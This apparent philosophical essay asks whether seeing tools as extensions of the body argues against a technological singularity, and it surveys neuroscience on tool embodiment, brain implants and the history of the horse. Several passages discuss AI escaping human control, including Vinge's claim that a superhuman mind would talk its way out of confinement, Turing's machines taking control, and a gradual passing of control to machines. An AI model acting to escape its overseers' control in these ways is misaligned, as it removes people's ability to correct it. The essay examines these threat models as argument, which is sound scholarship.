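# Technology as an extension of the human body, and whether that continuity argues against a singularity

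## The argument from tools, and what a singularity would be

Philosophers of technology have long described tools as extensions of the human body. On this view, a stick lengthens the arm, a telescope strengthens the eye and a notebook adds to the memory, and the history of technology is the history of people adding to their natural abilities. In *Technology and the Extension of Human Capabilities*, Lawson (2017) calls a theory an "extension theory" if it holds that artefacts extend the human organism by replicating, amplifying or supplementing its bodily or mental faculties. He traces the basic idea back at least to Aristotle.

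A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence, or human intelligence aided by machines, changes human affairs so fast or so deeply that people can no longer use past experience to predict what comes next. Mathematicians developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, and people who discuss it now usually mean a singularity caused by artificial intelligence (AI).

Writers disagree about whether AI will break with the past. Some argue that people have always extended themselves with tools and that AI is one more tool. They conclude that the singularity has already happened, will arrive too gradually to deserve the name, or will never arrive. Others accept the same history but conclude that a species that keeps extending its mind will eventually extend it beyond anything its history has prepared it for.

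### Noë's essay and its premises

In *The Singularity Is Already Here* (2012), an essay for a blog of the American broadcaster NPR, the philosopher of mind Alva Noë argues that the singularity has already happened: "We are the singularity." He says machines have already taken over the world, because people are machines and have amplified themselves with tools since the dawn of history. As people become skilled with a tool, the body schema, which is the brain's working model of the body's position and reach, extends to include it. This happened with sticks and rakes, and later with arrows, guns, rails and phones. Noë argues that the mind is extended in a similar way, because people think with words, pictures and other symbols that they made and share. He therefore calls human intelligence "naturally artificial" and thinks futurists are wrong to expect intelligent machines to take over at some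 later date.

The futurist Jamais Cascio (2011), in *Not Giving Up*, starts from a similar premise and concludes that no singularity will come. He writes that people and their technologies have evolved together for hundreds of thousands of years and that technology is part of what makes people human, so future technologies will not make anyone inhuman or posthuman. He is arguing against both the computer scientist Bill Joy, who feared that new technologies would cause human extinction, and the technologist Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to a singularity. Cascio objects that both men describe technology as a force beyond anyone's control and so encourage people to give up their say in it. This objection is a reason to dislike the two forecasts but no evidence that either is false, since a forecast can discourage people and still come true.

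Neither writer sets out his steps one by one. Written out, the argument from tools runs roughly as follows:

1. Tools extend human capacities, bodily and mental.
2. Each extension so far has continued the ones before it.
3. AI is another extension of this kind.
4. So AI will bring no break with the past.

Noë illustrates the second premise with sticks, rakes, guns and phones. The horse, the aeroplane and the internet would also work as examples, though they don't come from a particular author.

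A tool can continue earlier ones in a weak or a stronger sense. In the weak sense every tool does, because its makers built it with existing tools and knowledge, and its users learned it with the bodies and minds they already had. Nobody disputes this, but it implies nothing about speed, since even a tool that multiplied some capacity a thousandfold overnight would have been built with earlier tools. In the stronger sense, a tool continues earlier ones only if it raises the capacity in question by about as much as they did, over about as long a time, and leaves people in charge to about the same degree. Continuity in this sense would support the argument's conclusion, but establishing it requires measurements that a list of tools does not supply.

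Noë's own conclusion also differs from line 4. He accepts that a break occurs but places it in the past, by counting human beings as machines. The futurists he answers used "machine" to mean devices other than people. Calling people machines too does little to reassure someone who fears that an artificial system will outthink its makers.

### What "extension" means

The German philosopher Ernst Kapp gave the first detailed theory of technology as an extension of the body in *Grundlinien einer Philosophie der Technik* (1877). *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties* (Brey, 2000) compares it with two later theories. According to Brey, Kapp's central claim is that people unconsciously transfer the form, function and proportions of their bodies to the things they make. The bent finger becomes a hook, the hollow of the hand becomes a bowl, and the nerves become telegraph cables.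 Kapp also likened the railways to the system of blood vessels. He believed that an artefact that does an organ's work must also look like the organ. Brey offers fishing nets, books, lighters, telephones and aeroplanes as counterexamples. He thinks it evident that organs hardly served as the inspiration for these, although a determined reader could compare a net to webbed fingers or a wing to an outstretched arm.

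The aeroplane is enough to show that human anatomy does not limit invention. If Kapp had been right, every future machine would have had a model somewhere in the body. Steffen Steinert's review of extension theories, *Taking Stock of Extension Theory of Technology* (2015), defends a different part of Kapp's work, the idea that people come to understand their own bodies through their machines. William Harvey described the circulation of the blood after thinking of the heart as a mechanical pump, and some cognitive scientists explain thought by analogy with digital computers. Noë's remark that people are machines arguably belongs to this tradition.

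Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist, dropped the requirement that a tool resemble a body part in form. In *Understanding Media* (1964) he held that all technologies extend the physical and nervous system to increase power and speed. Clothing adds to the skin's control of heat, the wheel does the work of feet, and the radio and the telephone act as long-distance ears. On this account, an artefact must share a function with some human faculty and amplify it. Brey points to artefacts that share no such function, such as electric lamps, which give light when no human organ does. Explosives, electromagnets and roads have no interesting counterpart in the body either. A sufficiently abstract description can always supply some resemblance, such as that a hand and an ionizer both "transform matter", but it leaves the theory with little content.

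McLuhan also expected the series to reach an end. He wrote that the mechanical age had extended bodies in space, and that electric technology had since extended the central nervous system around the planet. He saw people rapidly approaching "the final phase of the extensions of man", which he identified as "the technological simulation of consciousness". Brey takes this to mean an era in which machines automate human intelligence and creativity. McLuhan also thought that every extension numbs the faculty it extends, and that people who rely too heavily on their extensions become "servomechanisms" to them. He held something very close to Noë's premises and still expected a culmination, so lines 1 to 3 of the argument are compatible with a dramatic ending. Line 4 requires the further premise that the series will continue as it has so far, and McLuhan disagreed with that.

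In *Hand's End* (1993), David Rothenberg shifted the theory's focus from organs to purposes, arguing that technology primarily extends human intentions. Steinert illustrates the idea with a farmer who wants to save a crop from crows. Instead of standing in the field all day waving, or hiring someone else to do it, the farmer puts up a scarecrow, which extends the farmer's intention into the field. Brey finds it hard to say what extending an intention would mean, and objects that the result is a theory of the human will rather than of human faculties.

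Rothenberg held that techniques can extend only those faculties whose workings people understand in mechanical terms, and he excluded judgement, morality and the "sense of place". This limit bears on AI because, if it stood, some human part would survive every advance in machinery. But the limit depends on what people can explain mechanically, so it moves if they learn to explain more.

Brey keeps Rothenberg's insight but changes what technology is said to extend. For Brey, an extension is an artefact that adds to the means, bodily or mental, by which a person carries out intentions. People start with only their own limbs, senses and minds. Someone standing under an unclimbable tree cannot reach an apple ten feet overhead, but could get it with a long stick, a ladder or a chainsaw. An artefact need not resemble an organ or share a function with one to be an extension, so electric light and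 aeroplanes are no longer a problem for the theory.

### Whether the definition settles anything about AI

Brey claims that his version has no counterexamples. Steinert agrees but sees this as its weakness. Anything outside the body that helps a person carry out an intention must either add a new ability or affect an old one, so it counts as an extension by definition. He concludes that the account is defensible but "philosophically uninteresting", because it does not distinguish technology from all the other means people use.

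Brey's definition is broad enough that he counts trained animals and other people as extensions. A landlord who cannot work out how many pounds of rice to plant may hire an expert to calculate it. The expert then extends the landlord's mind, as the hired planters extend his body. Brey's largest examples are what the historian Lewis Mumford called megamachines, whole populations organised under an absolute monarch to build pyramids or fight wars.

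The third premise is true, because an AI system that somebody uses for a purpose is an extension in Brey's sense. But the rice expert is also an extension, and the expert may know far more than the landlord, may have their own plans, and may one day leave with the accounts. Brey's definition is useful for classifying technology, but we can't use it to predict how technology will develop, because it doesn't depend on which party is more capable or how long the arrangement will last. A machine cleverer than every human being would still count as an extension for as long as people got it to serve their ends.

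Steinert observes that theories of extension concentrate on tools and machines that are more or less under human control. He asks whether machines that developed desires and interests of their own would stop being extensions, or remain extensions in the way that other sentient beings can be means to someone's ends. Either answer weakens the argument from tools. If such machines stop being extensions, the third premise is false of exactly the machines that worry people. If they remain extensions, the premise holds, but only in the sense in which employees and armies are extensions, and those have not always stayed obedient.

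Control is even harder to pin down if tools change what their users want. Rothenberg thought that new means give people new priorities and make them notice new shortcomings, which they then repair with more artefacts. Two critics whom Steinert discusses, Asle Kiran and Peter-Paul Verbeek, accuse extension theory of treating technology as a neutral means to goals that people have already fixed. Steinert replies that a theorist can accept both extension and this influence on the user. That seems right, but it is a problem for anyone whose argument relies on human intentions staying fixed as technology changes.

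Brey's paper also makes a finer distinction, which is more useful than the definition for judging particular cases. Some artefacts, such as a lighter, give people a new ability. Others work on an ability people already have, and these can relate to the organ in different ways. A car replaces the legs, which play no part in moving the driver along the road. Clothing supplements the skin, which continues to keep the body warm. A telescope enhances the eye by working with it, and is useless without it. Brey's example for mental work is a calculator, which performs a sum jointly with a user who knows which operations to perform and in what order. Cars and telescopes are both extensions, but a person contributes much less to a car's motion than to the view through a telescope. Calling AI an extension doesn't specify which of these relations it will have to human thought, and that relation can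 change while AI is still called an extension.

Steinert adds that nobody has said clearly what it takes to supplement a mind. A notebook helps its owner think. A pacemaker also helps, by keeping blood flowing to the brain, yet few would say that it supplements the owner's mental powers. An account of supplementing a mind therefore has to distinguish what belongs to a mental process from what merely keeps it going. Philosophers who defend the extended mind thesis, the claim that some objects outside the skull are literally parts of a person's mind, have to draw the same distinction.

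### What a singularity would be

The use of "singularity" to describe technological change goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to von Neumann to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes the passage in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* and remarks that von Neumann appears to have been thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman intellect.

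The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for a singularity. Good (1966) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by declaring that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good held that this would unquestionably lead to an "intelligence explosion", a feedback process in which intelligent machines design more intelligent machines, and that human intelligence would be left far behind. This remains the most discussed route to a singularity.

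Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His definition makes the first redesign plausible, since the machine is a better engineer than the people who built it, but an explosion also requires that later gains not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first redesign adds one unit of ability and each further redesign adds half as much as the last. The total gain is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which never exceeds 2, however many redesigns follow. If each gain is at least as large as the last, the total grows without limit, at a speed that depends on how long each redesign takes. Which pattern holds depends on how difficult the redesigns are, a factual question that can't be settled by definition.

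Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the best-known definition of the singularity in a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium, calling it "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought superhuman intelligence might come from computers, from large networks together with their users, from close links between a person and a computer, or from biology. He expected a rupture by analogy with the origin of human beings. Animals can often adapt no faster than natural selection works, but people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems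 thousands of times faster. He argued that a mind that ran such trials much faster still would differ from us roughly as much as we differ from other animals.

Vinge rejects the third premise. He writes that a machine of Good's kind would not be humankind's "tool", any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The comparison has force, but it assumes that the machine would have purposes apart from those of its owners, and it is weakened by the fact that rabbits did not design people. Vinge also thought that designers could not keep control of a machine much cleverer than themselves. He argued that a mind a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out of confinement.

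He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. If it never came, he expected hardware progress to level off because people would have failed to automate the design work on which further improvement depended. He thought the world would then have very powerful computers but no runaway improvement, and people would probably look back on the period as a golden age.

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil (2005) describes the singularity as a future period, rather than a single event, in which technological change will be so rapid and its impact so deep that human life will be irreversibly transformed. He says growth rates will stay finite throughout, and will appear to "rupture the fabric of human history" only to people who have not enhanced their minds with technology. He expects humans and machines to merge, but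 in a Q&A about the book he calls that merger "just the precursor" to machines that improve their own design in ever faster cycles.

Kurzweil starts from the same premise as Noë. He writes that our species seeks to extend its physical and mental reach beyond its current limits, and that this trait will remain unequivocally human after the singularity. He regards technological evolution as a continuation of biological evolution. Pointing out that AI continues a long history of extension doesn't count against his forecast, because the forecast is an extrapolation of that history.

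### Four kinds of break

These authors do not all predict the same thing, and "no break is coming" may be right about one prediction and wrong about another.

When a household replaces its copper telephone line with optical fibre, its download speed may rise a hundredfold in one afternoon and then stay there. This is a break in level, a sudden jump in a measured capacity to far above its earlier trend. The average across a whole country may still climb smoothly, because households switch on different days, so whether a technology jumped depends partly on whose capacity one measures. The argument from tools is strongest against breaks of this kind. Past technologies are good evidence of how often large jumps occur, and if they have been rare, one should expect few from AI unless there is a particular reason to think it different. Kurzweil could accept all this without changing his forecast,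 because his curve has no jump in it.

A break in rate is a lasting change in how fast a capacity grows. If a bank raises the interest on a savings account from 1 per cent to 5 per cent a year, the balance is the same on the day of the change as on the day before, but the money now doubles in about 14 years instead of about 70. A person who checked only for jumps in the balance would miss the change and badly misjudge the balance a few decades later. Noë's series from sticks to phones has no dates, so each item could continue the last even as the gaps between items grew shorter. Kurzweil claims that the gaps are shortening, with the rate at which people change their fundamental technical approaches doubling every decade in his models. He may be wrong, but showing that would require figures on the rate of change.

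Vinge defines a singularity as a point beyond which past experience no longer supports forecasts. A shopkeeper can use ten years of sales records to plan next summer's stock quite well, but the records are of little use once a bypass takes traffic out of town. A forecaster can also go wrong without such a break by using the wrong rule. In a parable of Kurzweil's, the owner of a lake sees lily pads covering less than 1 per cent of the water and leaves on holiday. The pads double every few days, and after seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, they cover the lake and kill the fish. The owner is surprised, but anyone who knew the doubling time could have predicted the week. Smooth growth can therefore surprise people even when it is predictable. Vinge makes the stronger claim that the future will become unknowable.

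Noë's essay may even support his opponents' case. He argues that language, pictures and other artefacts reorganised human consciousness and made people what they are. If so, a change that deep has happened at least once, and nobody who lived before it could have predicted the result from their own experience. Vinge uses much the same precedent when he compares the change he expects to the rise of human life on Earth. Anyone who calls the earlier transformation "the singularity" concedes that artefacts can bring about changes people could not have predicted, and gives no reason to think this can happen only once.

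The remaining kind of break is a break in control, the point at which people no longer supply the effort or the decisions that direct a process. A householder who once fed a stove by hand buys a boiler with a thermostat, and now supplies no effort but still chooses the temperature. A newer thermostat learns the household's habits and sets the temperature itself. The room need be no warmer than before, so control can pass from people to a machine without a break in level. It can also pass in small, convenient steps, without anyone giving it up on a single day.

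The argument from tools is weakest here, because calling a tool an "extension" assumes a person whose intentions it serves. J. C. R. Licklider saw this difficulty early, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), which helped found the study of how people and computers work together. He wrote that in older systems the human operator supplied the initiative, the direction and the criterion of success, while the mechanical parts were "mere extensions", first of the arm and then of the eye. But in some fields, machines had recently gone from extending people to replacing them. The operators who remained in the big computer-centred systems mainly did tasks that had proved infeasible to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". He suggested that one might call such systems "humanly extended machines".

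Alan Turing had gone further nine years earlier. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI, quotes him as expecting thinking machines to soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and, at some stage, "to take control". Licklider preferred not to argue with the enthusiasts. He conceded the distant future to machines but hoped for a long period of partnership first, which might last 10 years or 500. In that period, he wrote, people would set the goals and supply the motivations, "at least in the early years".

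## How the nervous system takes up rakes, artificial limbs and brain implants

Physiologists can test Noë's claim that the body schema of a skilled user grows to include their tools. Brey's definition of extension holds whether or not the claim is true. But if brains do absorb tools, it is easier to agree with Noë that people and their machines are one thing, and to hope that people could absorb an AI too.

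In a 1911 lecture cited in *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023), the neurologists Henry Head and Gordon Holmes suggested that the brain's model of the body can incorporate any object that matters to a person's movements, even the feather on a woman's hat.

Calling an object part of the body can mean several things. Schettler, Raja and Anderson (2019), in *The Embodiment of Objects*, separate the unconscious body schema from the body image, which is what people consciously perceive and believe about their bodies. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter hides a volunteer's hand behind a screen and strokes it and a visible rubber hand in time with each other. After 10 to 15 seconds, volunteers tend to report that the rubber hand feels like their own. In some experiments they still reached quite normally with the real hand, so the illusion had changed the body image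 but apparently not the schema.

The feeling is also easy to produce. In another study, experimenters put a sticking plaster on a volunteer's hidden hand and another on a table, and stroked both at the same time. Volunteers said the table felt like their hand, and their skin showed a stress response when an experimenter pulled at the table's plaster. Since people can feel this way about a table, the feeling that a car or a pencil is part of the body is weak evidence that it is. Movements and brain recordings are more reliable evidence.

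### Monkeys with rakes

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones* (1996), the neuroscientist Atsushi Iriki and his colleagues taught two macaques to fetch food with a rake. Each monkey pulled an out-of-reach pellet closer with the rake, then picked it up with its other hand. Japanese macaques rarely use tools in the wild, but *Tools for the body (schema)* (Maravita and Iriki, 2004) reports that more than thirty had learned to rake, and that the training takes about two weeks and never less.

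The researchers recorded from single neurons in a part of the parietal cortex where signals from touch and vision meet. Some neurons there fire when something touches the monkey's hand and also when the monkey sees something close to that hand. The region of space in which a visible object makes such a neuron fire is the neuron's visual receptive field, and it moves with the hand. The researchers mapped this field by moving a piece of food towards the hand and away again, and noting where the neuron responded.

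After five minutes of raking, the visual fields of some of these neurons had stretched to cover the whole length of the rake. In other neurons, which responded to touch around the shoulder and neck, the visual fields grew from the space within the arm's reach to the space within the rake's reach. Passively holding the rake or seeing it was not enough to stretch the fields. The enlargement faded once the monkey went back to using its hand (Bruner, Battaglia-Mayer and Caminiti, 2022, *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture*).

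Iriki's team later had monkeys rake for food while watching their own hands only on a video screen. Visual fields formed around the image of the hand and extended along the image of the rake. When the researchers showed only a spot at the tip of the tool, much like a computer cursor, the fields formed around the spot. Monkeys also snatched back their real hands when a picture of a snake or spider approached the hand on the screen. Maravita and Iriki suggest that neurons of this kind may underlie the feeling of being present in a video game.

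*Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction* (Iriki and Taoka, 2012) offers an explanation for why a monkey that uses no tools in the wild has neurons that adjust to them. A monkey's arm lengthens as it grows up, so its brain needs some way to track the arm's length, and the same neurons could adapt to the sudden lengthening that a rake provides. On this account, the rake uses a capacity that the monkey already had. The monkey's reach increases suddenly when it masters the rake, but the monkey still supplies all the force and direction.

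Raking also changes the brain's structure. Quallo and colleagues scanned three macaques repeatedly over six weeks, including two weeks of intensive daily training, and reported the results in *Gray and white matter changes associated with tool-use learning in macaque monkeys*. Grey matter increased in several regions as the monkeys got better at raking. Bretas, Taoka and colleagues (2020), in *Secondary somatosensory cortex of primates*, give the largest increase as 17 per cent, whereas Iriki and Taoka had earlier given a figure of up to 23 per cent. Both figures apply only to the most affected spots in the three animals' brains.

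The increase in grey matter shows that the monkeys learned something, but not that they came to treat the rake as part of their bodies. *Augmentation-related brain plasticity* (Di Pino, Maravita and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar increase in people after a week of learning to juggle, which isn't taken as evidence that the balls became part of their bodies. The increase disappeared when they stopped training, though they could still juggle.

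Iriki and Taoka draw a much larger conclusion from the monkeys, in an argument they call speculative. They suggest that early humans changed their surroundings with tools, that the new surroundings favoured brains better at handling tools, and that people with such brains made more tools. This feedback loop might explain why human evolution was so fast. It would also mean that extension has sped up over time, because each tool helped bring the next one sooner. Changes in three monkeys over a few weeks cannot establish a process that would have taken many generations. Still, the best-known evidence for Noë's claim about the body comes from the laboratory of Iriki, who does not think that extension proceeds at a steady pace.

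### People with sticks and grabbers

Researchers can seldom record from single neurons in people, so they look for changes in behaviour. Maravita and Iriki describe a patient with brain damage, P.P., who neglected one side of the space close to her body. When asked to mark the middle of a line within reach, she marked a point too far to the right. When the line was out of reach and she used a laser pointer, she marked the middle correctly. When she used a long stick to touch the same distant line, she again marked too far to the right, as though the stick had brought the line into the space close to her body.

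A second patient, B.V., could feel a touch on his left hand, but often missed it if a light appeared near his right hand at the same moment. A light further away interfered less. That distant light interfered more when he held a stick in his right hand and touched the place where the light appeared, but not when the stick just lay on the table.

Both results fit the idea that a tool changes how the brain treats the space within the tool's reach. But each comes from one person, and a third patient's results fit the idea less well. This patient made larger errors with a stick than with a laser pointer even when the line was close by, which suggests that the act of reaching mattered more than the distance.

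Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues (2009), in *Tool-use induces morphological updating of the body schema*, tested healthy people instead. After volunteers had used a mechanical grabber that lengthened the arm, they reached differently with the bare hand, and the team took this as a sign that the brain was still planning for a longer arm. Michael Arbib, who studies how the brain controls movement, was not convinced. He suggested in The Scientist's *Tool use alters brain's map of body* that people who have just put down an unfamiliar tool move less confidently and therefore more slowly. Cardinali replied that her volunteers had found the grabber easy from the start, and Maravita pointed out that only the features of movement linked to arm length had changed. These replies address the point about confidence fairly well, but they are weaker against Arbib's other suggestion, that the volunteers'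 sense of the surrounding space had altered rather than their sense of the arm.

### The case against absorption

Makin and Krakauer think there is poor evidence that the brain treats tools as part of the body. They mainly dispute a broader belief, that a region of the cortex can take on a new function after an injury or a change in the body. They would accept that a region had reorganised only if it received a new kind of input, performed a new kind of computation on it, and so produced new behaviour. After reviewing the classic studies, they conclude that none convincingly meets all three conditions. In their view, the brain instead strengthens existing connections.

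Maps of the brain can mislead. For example, researchers often map the fingers by assigning each spot in the hand area to whichever finger activates it most. When they numb the index finger with an injection and map the other four, the thumb and middle finger seem to have taken over the index finger's territory. But the same apparent takeover shows up in scans made before the injection if researchers leave the index finger out of the comparison. The neighbouring fingers were already activating that territory, but the original map didn't show this because it assigned each spot only to the finger that activated it most.

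They also criticise the rake experiment, pointing out that neurons that respond to both touch and sight are rare in the areas that Iriki's team recorded from, at about 6 per cent in another study. The team did not measure precisely how far the visual fields had grown, although the theory predicts that they should match the rake's reach. The visual responses vanished when the researchers replaced the food with something inedible, so the neurons may have been responding to the prospect of food, or to small preparatory muscle movements, which nobody recorded.

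The passive-holding control partly answers this objection, because it shows that having a rake in the hand isn't enough to expand the fields. But it doesn't rule out an effect of expected food, since a monkey that has just been raking has more reason to expect distant food than one that has only held the rake. Maravita and Iriki report better evidence for their interpretation: fields expanded for neurons that responded to touch on the hand or arm, but not for those that responded to touch on the fingers. A rake lengthens the arm but doesn't help the fingers grip, so we would expect this difference if the brain were tracking the tool's function. General excitement about food would presumably have affected both groups of neurons.

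Makin and Krakauer prefer experiments that directly compare the brain's responses to a tool and to a hand. In one such experiment, *Expert Tool Users Show Increased Differentiation between Visual Representations* (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2021) compared seven Londoners who regularly used a litter picker, some of them for years, with twelve novices. A litter picker is a long-handled gripper for collecting rubbish. Everyone lay in a scanner and watched videos of a hand, a litter picker or a pair of tongs grasping objects, and the researchers measured how much the patterns of brain activity differed between the three. The experts' patterns for hand and litter picker were less alike than the novices', and this held for five of the seven experts individually. If practice made the brain treat a tool more like a hand, the experts' patterns should have been more alike.

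Maimon-Mor and Makin (2020), in *Is an artificial limb embodied as a hand?*, found much the same in people with artificial limbs. The users' brain responses to their own limb resembled responses to a hand less than two-handed people's responses to a similar-looking limb did. The more a person used an artificial limb in daily life, the more distinctly their brain grouped such limbs apart from both hands and tools. If absorption came from skill and long use, these people should have shown it most clearly.

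These results count against the simplest version of Noë's claim, but they have limits. Makin is an author of both imaging studies and the review that relies on them, so the three papers are not from independent groups. The participants also watched videos rather than handling anything, and Makin and Krakauer acknowledge that the parts of the brain that control movement might treat tools differently from the parts that recognise them. Gallivan, McLean and colleagues (2013), in *Decoding the neural mechanisms of human tool use*, had already found evidence of this. They scanned people who were about to act with either a hand or a tool. Some frontal and parietal areas showed a common pattern for an action whether the person was about to use the hand or the tool, while other areas showed different patterns for each.

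Makin and Krakauer conclude that "there is no strong scientific evidence" for the intuition that a tool becomes an extension of the body. That seems right if "extension" means that the brain comes to treat the tool as a limb, because a skilled user's brain appears to represent the tool in detail but as something distinct from a hand. It seems too strong if it also covers planning and reaching, where some evidence suggests that the brain temporarily adjusts for a tool's length. Such an adjustment is compatible with Makin and Krakauer's wider theory, because Iriki and Taoka's suggestion about growing arms also appeals to a pre-existing capacity.

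### Brain implants

An implant can let a person control a device without using their hands. Di Pino and colleagues describe artificial hands whose users have electrodes in the cortex or in the nerves of the arm. A computer works out the intended movement from the signals the electrodes pick up. The researchers see this as a sharp break with earlier tools, partly because they think no bottleneck remains between the brain and the things it acts on.

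If Makin and Krakauer are right, such devices work because the brain stays largely as it was. They describe a man whose cortex still showed a separate area for each missing finger when he tried to move it, more than 30 years after he lost his arm. In a paralysed patient, weak electrical stimulation of the hand area still produced sensations in the hand. If other functions had taken over these regions, there would be little left for an implant to read or stimulate. The same stability may limit devices meant to add abilities. Makin and Krakauer warn that devices such as extra limbs must use pathways that already serve the body, and so may offer less than their designers hope.

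Speech implants have given some of the clearest results. A patient who can no longer speak intelligibly tries to say a sentence, and electrodes record activity in the part of the cortex that controls the mouth and throat. A neural network, trained on sentences the patient has already attempted, estimates which speech sounds the patient is trying to make. A language model then picks the most likely words, so the software fills in some of the predictable parts of what the patient has chosen to say.

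*A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett and colleagues, 2023) reports a speed of 62 words a minute for one patient, with about one word in four wrong from a vocabulary of 125,000. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card and colleagues, 2024) reports over 97 per cent of words correct for another patient, who conversed at about 32 words a minute. *A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication* (Littlejohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that produced audible speech for one patient with very little delay, at about 47 words a minute, from a vocabulary of roughly a thousand words.

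People speak at around 150 words a minute in ordinary conversation, so these implants restore only part of the ability the patients had lost. None of the three trials tested whether an implant could convey a healthy person's thoughts faster than speech. Each trial had only one patient, so we also can't tell much from them about what a typical user would achieve.

### Ten bits a second

An implant may not be able to transmit information much faster than speech does. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

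Zheng and Meister's simplest example is a fast typist, who manages 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is 10 characters a second. A character picked at random from 26 letters would carry 4.7 bits, but a character of English carries only about 1 bit, because readers can guess many letters from the text before them. After "q", for example, the next letter is nearly always "u". The typist therefore produces about 10 bits a second. They get figures of the same order for people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded or memorise packs of cards. They estimate that data flows into the senses at around a billion bits a second.

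The same method gives about 5 bits a second for an implant producing 62 words a minute, before allowing for errors, and about 12 bits a second for conversation at 150 words a minute. By this estimate, Di Pino and colleagues were wrong to think the bottleneck had gone. Electrodes can bypass the muscles, but the person still has to decide what to say.

Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) dispute the estimate in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, arguing that it neglects the continuous work of controlling a body. A typist also sits upright, breathes and adjusts dozens of muscles, and none of this appears in the text. The disagreement is partly about what to count. A measure of how hard the nervous system works should include posture and muscle control, but a measure of how quickly a person can tell a machine what to do should count only the choices that affect the instruction. Typing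 and speech are reasonable guides to that speed. Even a figure ten times higher would be tiny beside the millions of bits a second that a home internet connection carries.

A monkey with a rake can correct the tool's path at every moment, because the rake moves only as fast as the arm. A person can't steer a machine this way if it takes thousands of steps while they type a sentence. They can still set it a goal, choose between plans it offers or tell it to stop. These messages can matter a great deal even though they are short, since one bit is enough to call off a project. So slow communication with a machine doesn't by itself prevent people from choosing its goals.

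The machine must settle whatever the instruction leaves open. If someone asks for a garden shed and leaves the rest to the builder, the builder chooses the hinges, the timber and perhaps where the door goes. The faster the machine works, the more such choices it makes for each one the person makes, even if it never disobeys. To judge these choices, the person has to read or listen to an account of them, which is also slow.

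Kurzweil and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have both hoped that people will keep up by merging with their machines. Zheng and Meister think the limit lies in thought itself, rather than in the fingers or the tongue, which a better implant might bypass. If they are right, a merged person could keep pace only by letting the machine make some of the decisions, and could not easily tell which decisions had been their own.

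## The horse

A rider chooses the road and the pace but leaves many other decisions, such as where to step, to the horse. People have ridden horses for at least four thousand years, so there is a long record of what happens when an extension of the body makes some of its own decisions. The horse is also the standard example of a worker that machines replaced.

### Speed, load and range

A person walks at about 3 miles an hour and can cover 20 or 30 miles in a day. The best marathon runners hold about 13 miles an hour, but only for a couple of hours. A horse gallops at 25 to 30 miles an hour, though a healthy one can typically do so for only 8 to 12 miles, according to *The Crowds Cheered On*, a National Park Service leaflet. Riders for the Pony Express, an American mail service of the 1860s, changed horses all day and averaged about 10 miles an hour, by Legends of America's estimate. They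 kept up that pace for 75 to 100 miles, which no runner could match.

Most people who used horses traveled slowly. *Faster Than Life*, a book chapter on how inventions change societies, puts the ordinary farm wagon at two to four miles an hour, which is walking speed. A well-sprung coach with four fit horses might reach eight to ten on a good road in good weather, if the driver changed the team every hour or so. The 200 miles from New York to Boston took at least three days, and the 330 miles from London to Edinburgh could take two weeks.

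For a farmer or a carter, the horse mainly added pulling power. With a good harness, a horse delivers about 50 per cent more power than an ox, according to Cambridge Blog's *Efficient Equine Transport* (2009). In northern Europe this helped farmers plough and harvest in short spells of good weather, and the quicker journey to the fields let them live in larger villages. Land transport was still expensive. In the United States, moving a ton of goods 30 miles overland cost as much as shipping it 3,000 miles across the Atlantic.

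### When people began to ride

In *Widespread horse-based mobility arose around 2200 bce in Eurasia*, Librado, Tressières and colleagues (2024) used the genomes of 475 ancient horses to date the spread of the horse as a means of transport. They found that the ancestors of modern domestic horses began to multiply rapidly around 2200 BCE, and that their breeding population grew nearly fourteenfold within about 30 generations. Breeders were mating close relatives, which wild horses avoid, and had cut the average time between generations from about 7.4 years to 3.5. The new horses later replaced almost every local population in Eurasia. An earlier study, *The origins and spread of domestic horses from the Western Eurasian steppes*, had traced them to the lower Volga and Don region.

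Breeders also changed the animal. *Animal domestication*, an announcement from CNRS, the French national research organisation, describes how a rare mutation affecting the GSDMC gene suddenly became common just before these horses spread. Altering the gene in mice flattened the spine and improved coordination, and the researchers think the mutation made horses easier to ride. Another mutation that breeders favoured probably made horses more docile.

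Some archaeologists think riding began much earlier. In *Horse genetics, archaeology, and the beginning of riding*, Anthony, Trautmann and Heyd (2026) argue that people managed, milked and rode several populations of horses from at least the fourth millennium BCE. At Botai, a settlement in Kazakhstan from around 3500 BCE, five of 19 measurable horse teeth show wear like that from a rope bit. Researchers produced similar wear by riding modern horses with bits of rope and other organic materials for 150 hours each. Anthony and colleagues also cite skeletons from the steppe with changes typical of habitual riders.

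The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Librado and colleagues accept that people at Botai kept horses, and do not rule out some riding elsewhere before 2200 BCE, but they deny that riding carried large numbers of people over long distances before then. If both sides are right about their own evidence, riding developed gradually over a thousand years or more, and then the supply of suitable horses grew very quickly.

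### A letter to California

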